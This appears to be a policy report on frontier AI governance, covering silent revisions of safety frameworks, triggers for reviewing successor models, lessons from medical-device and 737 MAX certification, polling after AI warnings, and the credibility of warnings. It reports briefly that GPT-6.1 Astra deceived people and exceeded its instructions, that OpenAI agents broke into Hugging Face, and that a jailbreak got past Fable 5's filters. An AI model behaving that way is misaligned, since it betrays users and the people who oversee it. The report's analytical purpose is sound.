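The 60 changes to triggers and thresholds in these revisions had a strict rate of 60% and a lenient rate of 18%, the lowest lenient rate of any category. Companies usually mentioned that their triggers had changed, but often didn't say how. OpenAI's list of revisions left out some changes entirely, including its exception for fine-tuned models.

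Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore left out both kinds of change about equally often, but they described the first kind more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything.

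The exact rates are uncertain. Claude models did much of the first classification and all of the independent checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu designed the classification rules and also settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models often disagreed with the final classification on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, which affects the strict rate more than the lenient one. The finding that most changes were weakenings held up better in these checks.

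The law already requires some explanation of these revisions. California gives a developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and the EU Code requires a log of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy both rules while leaving out individual changes, and proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. Anthropic published one for five of its eight revisions of the policy, but not for the 2026 rewrite that removed the policy's compute trigger.

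### Compute, capability and time as triggers

Developers know early how much compute they plan to use, so regulators can use that figure to decide which training runs to examine in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, which may be too late to prevent harm or theft. Compute is also easy to count, and a high limit spares small companies.

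The case for compute depends on larger training runs being the main source of progress, and Belfield accepts that it is weaker if better methods matter more. Compute is also a better basis for choosing which developers to regulate than for choosing which successors to review. Belfield expected a few companies to do frontier training runs once or twice a year, but by late 2026 developers were releasing new versions every few weeks, and they can give a version a browser without any extra training.

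A compute trigger can at least catch gradual growth if the developer compares each new version with the last one that had a full review. If each version uses 20% more effective compute than the one before, the eighth version after a review uses about 4.3 times as much as the reviewed model (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3), which exceeds a fourfold limit. Comparing each version only with its immediate predecessor would never trigger a review, because the increase would always be 20%.

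Capability is closer to what people worry about, but measuring it takes work and judgment. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it wanted. A fixed benchmark score is more objective. The coding company Magic, for example, used 50% on the programming test LiveCodeBench as a trigger. But a benchmark covers only some abilities and can become too easy.

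Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to check and the only one of the three that works when nobody has noticed a change. It also accounts for changes outside the model, such as new jailbreaks or better tools for attackers. But elapsed time alone is too slow a trigger for successors, because a developer that reviews its models every six months and releases one every month would release several without a review.

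Because of these weaknesses, a combination of triggers makes more sense than any single one. Every successor could get a short set of automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. New tools, substantial further training or weaker safeguards would require deeper tests of the risks they affect before release, regardless of the short tests' results. The developer would also have to do a full review if six months had passed since the last one. The EU Code contains most of these elements, but it lets the developer choose when to run the lighter tests and judge whether a change is material. Setting the minimum tests and the list of changes in advance would leave less to the judgment of a company that wants to release its model.

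## Reviewing only what changed in medical devices and aircraft

For decades, regulators have often let manufacturers of medical devices and aircraft get a new product approved by comparing it with an older one and examining only the differences. This saves a lot of work, but dangerous faults got through in a line of hip implants and in the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

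The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Medium-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually take a quicker route called 510(k) clearance. As *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* explains, a manufacturer using this route has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

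Substantial equivalence is a weaker claim than safety. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, it supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no hazards and works at least as well as the predicate. If the predicate is unsafe, its successor may be too. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate.

The predicate can be another company's device and may have reached the market by the same route. This can create long chains of comparisons in which small differences accumulate. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, compares this "predicate creep" to a game of telephone. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each, including one from before 1976 with 183. The FDA's website had no clinical data for any of the eleven. The manufacturers may have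 had unpublished evidence, but outsiders could not check what the later comparisons relied on.

The main benefit of reviewing only what changed is speed. Kim counts about 750 clearances a quarter under 510(k), compared with about 200 premarket approvals, and cites an older estimate that the average 510(k) review took 20 hours. Full clinical testing of every improved wheelchair would delay useful products and take reviewers away from riskier ones.

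Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, of which 197 (6.2%) were later recalled, 11 of them in the most serious recall class. We can't tell from these figures how many recalls a fuller review would have prevented. Comparing them with recalls after premarket approval wouldn't settle the question either, because devices that need premarket approval are riskier.

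Comparing each function of a new device with a different older device can miss problems that arise only when the functions work together, and a single failure can harm many people. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its ASR metal-on-metal hip implants in 2003 and 2004. One version, the ASR XL, had six predicates (older devices used for comparison), but according to Kim none of them covered its full combination of functions.

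The metal surfaces of some ASR hips wore against each other and released tiny metal particles into patients' bodies, causing pain and inflammation. Australia's national joint registry published the first reports of high rates of revision (repeat operations) in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty* dates DePuy's recall of the implants to 2010. By then, surgeons had implanted more than a million metal-on-metal hips of all makes. The registries revealed the fault by following patients for years, which no comparison on paper could have done.

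### How small steps add up

Suppose a regulator lets each version be up to 3% worse than the last, because a difference that small is hard to measure or seems harmless. If every version is 3% worse, the tenth successor has only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the original's quality, even though no single review would have found a drop of more than 3%.

Missed faults accumulate too. If each change-only review has a 5% chance of missing a serious fault, and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of ten reviews misses such a fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

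| Successors | Lowest permitted quality, compared with the original | Chance of at least one missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 5% |
| 5 | 86% | 23% |
| 10 | 74% | 40% |
| 20 | 54% | 64% |

The quality column is a worst case, since most manufacturers try to improve their products. The second calculation assumes that misses are independent from one review to the next. If every review uses the same tests and has the same blind spots, the misses will tend to occur together. The chance of at least one miss will then be below 40%, but a reviewer who misses a fault once will probably keep missing it.

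Change-only review also gives reviewers fewer chances to correct a mistake, because once a fault gets through, the next reviewer treats the faulty part as already approved. Under full review, somebody examines that part again each time. If each full review independently had a 5% chance of missing the fault, only 0.25% of such faults would get through two reviews.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved one measure and worsened the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

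In one simulation, each software update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update looked acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The software got steadily worse when the simulated regulator compared updates only with the latest approved version. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version controlled the decline.

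Comparing each update only with the original can let software lose its later gains, because an update that is worse than the current version may still be acceptable beside the first. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved, and the software lost most of its later gains under this policy. Comparing each update with the latest version gave the best average accuracy in this simulation, because the stricter policies were slower to approve good updates. An AI developer that compares a successor with the last fully reviewed model should therefore also compare it with the best version since then.

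### Changes approved in advance

Software changes much more often than a hip implant. *FDA draft guidance for AI change control shifts workload* (McCarty, 2023) reported that developers of AI-based devices kept having to return to the FDA for seemingly modest updates. The FDA responded with the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get permission for specified future changes when it first submits the device.

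According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
- how they will affect the device's safety and effectiveness

A plan might let a company retrain a scan-reading program on images from more hospitals, provided the new version passes a test fixed in advance. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make each listed change without a new submission. The usual rules apply to any other change.

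This requires manufacturers to do more of the work at the start. The lawyer Brad Thompson told McCarty that the draft version "hugely increases the burden on developers to plan ahead", though companies might accept that to avoid repeated filings. The safety advantage is that the manufacturer commits to a test before it knows the result.

The guidance also limits predicate creep by preventing updates that only the manufacturer has checked from becoming the standard for other companies' devices. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a competitor using an updated device as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared a later one.

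Advance approval works best when the manufacturer can predict its changes and test their effects, which is difficult with generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use it. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual testing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked about change control when another company develops the underlying model. An update by that company could alter the device even if the device's manufacturer changed nothing.

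Regulators could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with repeated benchmark tests and clinicians checking samples of the output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that its ideas are for discussion and are not yet policy.

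### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new type of aircraft must meet current US safety rules. A changed version of an approved type, called a derivative, can be certified by amending the earlier certificate. The manufacturer must show that the changes and the areas they affect meet the current rules, but it does not have to reassess unaffected areas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can allow older rules where meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little safety.

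The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX, the plane's twelfth derivative, in 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an estimate that the MAX would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Most of that saving probably came from reusing the design rather than from the lighter review. Keeping the cockpit similar also made retraining pilots cheaper.

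Boeing listed 201 significant changes between the 737 MAX and the previous 737. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, killing 346 people on board.

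The FAA asked a panel of experts from the United States and nine foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft. It also found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond.

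The sensor fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed it and none of the changes affected how it worked. But MCAS made the sensor much more important, because a false reading could now make it push the nose down. The panel recommended that reviewers examine the areas affecting a change as well as the areas affected by it.

Boeing also received an exception from a newer rule on warning pilots about faults. Boeing's staff had noted that complying fully would add considerable cost and delay, and the FAA accepted that full compliance was impractical. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, some experts think a modern warning system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

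Change-only review was one of several causes of the 737 MAX crashes. MCAS became much more aggressive during development, but Boeing did not consistently update its safety analyses, and the FAA never fully understood the system. The committee also blamed production pressure, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight. A full review based on the same poor information might also have missed the fault. Aircraft certification still has a very good record overall. The panel put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

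### How far the comparison applies to AI

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article based on research by the Future Society, a policy organisation, argues that AI updates should get the same kind of targeted reassessment as changes to aircraft and medical devices. The researchers examined 143 changelogs, the developers' own lists of updates, from five AI companies between October 2023 and January 2025. They judged that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on improving safety. The first category was broad enough to include putting an existing model on a new platform, so the figure doesn't mean most updates were dangerous. The article recommends a comprehensive assessment when an update adds capabilities, features or platforms, and a simpler one or none for minor improvements.

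A change can trigger a safety review and the review can still be too narrow, as happened with the 737 MAX. In 2012 the FAA classified the MAX as a significant change, so the aircraft got a targeted reassessment, but the reassessment left out an unchanged sensor on which a new system depended. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving a model a web browser and testing only the browser. Weak resistance to prompt injection may do little harm in a chatbot, but it becomes dangerous once the model can act on what it reads online.

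The comparison is weaker when the developer retrains the model. Boeing could at least identify the sensor as unchanged. Retraining can alter any of a model's behaviour, so the developer may not be able to safely leave any part out of the review. Kim similarly objects to clearing medical AI by comparison, because two models with similar designs may behave quite differently, whereas similar physical devices usually work in similar ways. The FDA has nevertheless cleared 1,195 of 1,247 AI-based devices through 510(k), some of them by comparison with earlier devices that did not use AI. Kim proposes regulating medical AI like drugs or creating a separate centre to evaluate it.

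A medical device also has a stated purpose, which limits what reviewers must test. A frontier model has thousands of uses, so the inheritance argument needs evidence about far more kinds of behaviour. The EU's rule for similar models partly addresses this problem by treating each risk separately. It also usually requires a fully assessed reference model, which prevents most long chains of comparisons like those under 510(k).

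Successors follow one another much faster in AI than in aviation. Boeing took half a century to produce twelve derivatives of the 737, and the MAX took about five years to certify. At the pace of Google's Gemini 4 releases, ten small updates would take about five months, so the changes could add up to a serious one before anyone had much experience with the earlier versions.

Device and aircraft manufacturers need a regulator's permission, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a change matters. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI after taking several preparatory steps. The 737 MAX shows that approval regulation has limits too, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

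Successors to medical devices and aircraft are allowed to rely on old results largely because repeating a clinical trial or a programme of test flights is slow and expensive. An AI developer can rerun many of its automated tests on a new model within days, so it has little reason to reuse the old results of those tests. It can reserve change-only review for work that is hard to repeat, such as long studies by outside experts.

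## Public attention after each warning

US officials reacted to the warning about Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, but surveys before and after it found little change in what Americans thought of AI. By September 2026, after broader warnings from AI companies, more liberals than in 2023 feared that AI could end humanity, while conservatives' views had hardly changed. Most polls ask about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to a warning about one model.

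### From warning to routine use

In February 2019 OpenAI warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and the press reported that the model was too dangerous to release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, testified before the US Congress in June and presented staged release as a prototype for other developers. OpenAI published the full model in November, when people were already using smaller versions to correct grammar and complete code.

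Mythos Preview went through much the same steps faster. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and federal agencies were testing it before mid-May. President Trump signed an order on examining frontier models on 2 June. A week later Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which had comparable abilities, with filters limiting their use. By July, after an 18-day suspension, customers were using Fable 5 for ordinary programming.

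The September 2026 warnings fit this sequence less well because they were about the whole industry. Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI paused some training and then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

Headlines have described GPT-2 and Mythos Preview in nearly the same words. The Next Web called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" when OpenAI released it, and Understanding AI used the phrase for Mythos Preview. The Decoder used it, in quotation marks, for both models.

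The phrase sounds more final than the companies' statements. OpenAI had called withholding GPT-2 an experiment. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but The Decoder reports that the company intended to make equally capable models widely available after trying out safeguards on a less risky one. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have mistaken Fable 5's release for a change of mind.

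### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to a problem can rise and fall even if the problem itself hardly changes. He described five stages:

1. Experts know about the problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem.
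3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged or bored and another problem attracts their attention.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the institutions that people set up to deal with it often survive.

The first three stages fit specialists' reaction to Mythos Preview fairly well. Security researchers were already worried in late March, when Thomas Ptacek published an essay called "Vulnerability Research Is Cooked". Project Glasswing then offered a remedy. The drawbacks became clear when volunteers could not keep up with the reports and Fable 5's filters blocked harmless work.

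The fifth stage fits GPT-2. The Decoder reports that other developers did not adopt staged release, but that safety testing before launch, system cards and rewards for finding faults became standard practice.

The fourth stage, when public interest declines, is harder to find with AI. Surveys show that concern about AI stayed high, and developers now release models so often that another warning may arrive before interest in the last one has faded. Critics of Downs have also said he neglected how attention can last and how related issues can strengthen or weaken it. Both points apply to AI, which people also connect with jobs and electricity bills.

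### Attention before and after Mythos Preview

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the most useful survey, which interviewed largely the same people before and after the announcement. About 1,300 US adults took part in each of two waves, and 1,241 took part in both. The first wave ran from 17 February to 20 March, and the second from 16 June to 19 July.

| Share of US adults who | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
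|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% | −2 |
| Expected AI's effect on the US to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Thought government had done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Opposed new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The survey found a big change in views on data centers, so it was large enough to detect one. It found no clear change in what effect people expect AI to have or in whether they want regulation, though it could have missed a shift of a few points.

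It could also have missed a short burst of attention. The first wave ended 18 days before Anthropic's announcement and the second began ten weeks after it, so public interest might have risen sharply in April and faded by June. Daily counts of news stories or web searches would measure such a burst better.

Talk of misusing GPT-2 had declined by mid-May 2019 in the online forums that OpenAI monitored. This matches Downs's fourth stage, but it is limited evidence because it covers only a few communities, which OpenAI was watching because it expected trouble from them.

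People can also worry about something without paying it much attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not put AI in their top two.

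### Polls on speed and human survival

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Fox News result from January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports one from February. YouGov (2026) asked the question in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers the September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

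| Poll in 2026 | Timing | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Before Mythos Preview | 59% | 6% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | Before Mythos Preview | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | A month after its announcement | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | During the September warnings | 64% | 8% |

All four polls found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and most already thought so before Anthropic's warning. The polls do not establish that alarm peaked in May, because the pollsters worded the question differently and 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, which left fewer people to choose the other answers. YouGov itself asked a similar question only three weeks later and found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the overall figure must have been below 71%.

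Measuring a trend requires asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In a poll that ended five days before the Mythos announcement, 45% of 1,099 adults were concerned (YouGov, 2026), which is not a meaningful difference. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a late 2024 survey with very similar wording, so concern may have dipped and recovered before Mythos was announced.

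By September 2026, liberals had become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 61%, up from 42% in 2023, and among conservatives at 44%, compared with 45%. We can't tell whether the liberal increase came before or after Mythos Preview. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add only about five points to the national figure, and the April poll was too small to rule out a rise of that size.

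Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. YouGov's figure in April was 45%, but YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race. A possible threat is easier to worry about than extinction, so the two results don't show a 28-point rise in concern.

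Other September polls suggest that the warnings had some effect. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry grew in Britain during a week of warnings. These polls were taken too close to the warnings to show whether the effect lasted, and they ended well before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

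### Whether concern fell after release

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports responses to a question that Pew has asked since 2021. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, though prominent researchers also issued warnings in 2023. If using a model reassured people, concern should have fallen once Fable 5 and later models went on sale.

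Pew collected the data for its 2026 figure of 52% from 22 to 28 June, after Anthropic had released Fable 5 but while the model was suspended, so the figure can't show how people felt once it was in routine use. The total was steady, but between 2024 and 2026 concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Quinnipiac's polls cover a longer part of the sequence. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between the two polls, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra became generally available. The warnings and releases had no noticeable lasting effect on answers to this question. Pew's series began two years after GPT-2, so it doesn't measure concern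 in 2019.

Worry about jobs grew more clearly. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected job losses over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. These results and the change in views on data centers suggest that people respond more to effects they expect at work or near home than to warnings about what a model can do to software.

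### The reaction in Washington

Mythos Preview changed how the government treated Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Just Security reported that the model's abilities made the administration reconsider. Several agencies, including the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, bypassed the ban to test how Mythos could help defenders. The model was fairly clearly the cause of the change, because the agencies wanted Mythos in particular.

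The link to the June executive order is less certain. Just Security reported before mid-May that the White House was considering an order to vet new models before release, and that CAISI had agreed with three more developers to test their models in advance. Its article presented both as signs that the administration might stop leaving safeguards to the companies. The order Trump signed on 2 June focused on hacking, the danger Anthropic had described eight weeks earlier.

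Mythos Preview probably influenced the order, given the order's timing and subject, but the government might have acted without Anthropic's warning. AI models across the industry were getting better at hacking. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had already noticed that AI-written security reports had suddenly become much better. To separate the two causes, we would need to know what officials were drafting before 7 April, or hear from the people who wrote the order.

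Public pressure probably mattered less. About two-thirds of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the Annenberg survey found no clear increase after the announcement. But its second wave began after Trump signed the order, which may have satisfied some people who had wanted more regulation in April.

### Whether warnings work as advertising

Some researchers dismissed the GPT-2 warning as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder. In 2026 the developer and commentator Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. This accusation is more serious if warnings increase sales and holding a model back costs the company little.

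The effect on sales is hard to measure. Anthropic's revenue was already growing very fast when it announced Mythos Preview, so later growth could have simply continued that trend. The announcement also contained impressive test results, which would have attracted customers even without a warning. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019 and later gave GPT-2 away, so it could gain only reputation, or the staff and investment that reputation brings.

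Withholding Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic little. The company offered its partners credits worth up to $100 million, a little over one day's revenue at its annual rate of $30 billion at the time. The credits also worked as a free trial, since partners would have to pay to continue afterwards. Anthropic was short of computing power and could use the same machines to serve its other models, so it gave up only the difference between what Mythos Preview would have earned on those machines and what the other models did earn. An outsider can't calculate that difference from the prices alone.

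A company's warnings can also hurt it when people believe them. Officials might have worried less about the jailbreak that led them to suspend Fable 5 if Anthropic had not spent two months explaining how dangerous the abilities its filters blocked were. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

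The warnings don't seem to have worked well as advertising to the general public. In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The share of adults using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the two Annenberg waves, though summer holidays from school and work could account for some of the drop. A warning about hacking could still have helped Anthropic sell to corporate security teams, whose purchases would not show up in an opinion poll.

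## Whether a warning is credible after earlier ones passed

People who remember the warnings about GPT-2 have some reason to discount the next one. The strength of that reason depends on why nothing terrible followed. Such a warning may have been wrong, but it may also have helped prevent the harm, or come too early.

### Four ways a warning can pass

A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that did not exist. If a developer says its model can write working exploits and outside testers find it can't, people should trust that developer less.

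A real hazard can also be averted. If defenders repair a flaw before attackers find it, the public sees no attack, just as if the flaw had never existed. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the response changed, such as a repaired flaw that outside experts had confirmed attackers could use.

The harm may instead arrive later than the warner predicted. Getting the timing wrong is still a serious mistake, because a precaution taken three years early may have ended by the time anyone needs it.

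Finally, the warning may have been weaker than people remember. Someone who says that a danger can't be ruled out isn't proved wrong when nothing happens. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, compares a properly worded warning to fire insurance, which was not a mistake just because the house didn't burn down. The comparison is limited because insurers know how many houses burn each year, while nobody has such a record for frontier models.

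In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner similarly sorted 88 health and environmental scares that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four were false positives: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

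Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the criteria were too generous to the warners. For example, the researchers had treated some uncertain statistical associations as proof that a substance caused harm, so they could have labelled a nonexistent risk as real. Their count also excludes alarms that regulators ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but a listener deciding whom to believe would count that claim against the people who made it. Four in 88 therefore underestimates how often warners are wrong. The large unsettled group is probably a better guide to what to expect when scoring AI warnings.

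### The record so far

| Claim | Predicted harm | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the full GPT-2 may be unsafe to publish | Cheap, mass-produced deceptive text | February 2019 | Came later, with better models; headlines also overstated the claim |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is too good at hacking for general release | Attackers exploit flaws before defenders repair them | April 2026 | Unsettled; no surge in attacks by the end of June, and possibly some averted |
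| US government: a jailbreak makes Fable 5 a security risk | Hostile groups get past the hacking filters | June 2026 | Probably a false alarm, judging by the published tests |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | New routes to severe cyberattacks | September 2026 | Unsettled; only vetted defenders have the most dangerous functions |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra falls short of the bar for release | The model deceives users and exceeds its instructions | September 2026 | Averted for customers, because OpenAI did not sell it |
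| Google: Gemini 4 Argon needs a phased release | Help with cyberattacks and weapons | September 2026 | Unsettled; the public version has safeguards |
| Amodei: capabilities are outpacing safety work | Developers cannot keep new models safe | September 2026 | Unsettled; the warning had no date |

The warning closest to a false alarm came from the government rather than a developer, but that assessment relies largely on Anthropic's own tests. The government's request to delay GPT-5.6 can't be judged right or wrong, because nobody has published a specific harm that officials expected.

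The case that harm was averted is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had already seen the model deceive people and overstep its instructions. With Mythos Preview, defenders repaired real flaws, but we don't know which of them attackers would have found.

Whether a warning appears to have been right depends heavily on when it is judged. The Decoder wrote in April 2026 that the harms feared from GPT-2 had not materialised when OpenAI released the full model. That was true in November 2019, but a few years later criminals and propagandists were using language models in much the ways predicted. All the 2026 warnings are less than nine months old, so judging them now could lead to the same mistake.

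A fair record would also include harm that no one warned about. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which none of these warnings predicted. People whose warnings miss dangers like that are unreliable, but not because they are too alarmist.

### What false alarms do to listeners

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied whether people discount warnings, which is a separate question from whether they should, in the laboratory experiments he describes in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. He measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductance.

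Breznitz found that after he cancelled a threatened shock, people reacted less to the next threat. The effect was stronger when the first threat had seemed likely and when the second resembled it. Telling people afterwards why he had cancelled the shock did not restore his credibility. When volunteers could protect themselves at any point during three minutes of successive warnings, most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began.

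Fear in a laboratory only roughly predicts behaviour in a real emergency. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

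Those effects are large and held up when the ratio was measured over different areas and periods. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their model left out.

In an experiment, researchers can control the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before it recommended salt. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports the results for 354 participants:

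| Chance of freezing that triggered advice to salt | Share of salting advice that was a false alarm | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Final balance from always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | $0 |

A freeze cost five times as much as the salt, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in five. As a result, even the best advice was wrong 64% of the time when it recommended salt. Any good system for warning of severe harm will produce many false alarms for the same reason. Yet people rated the advice that would have left them with nothing as slightly more trustworthy, because it raised fewer false alarms.

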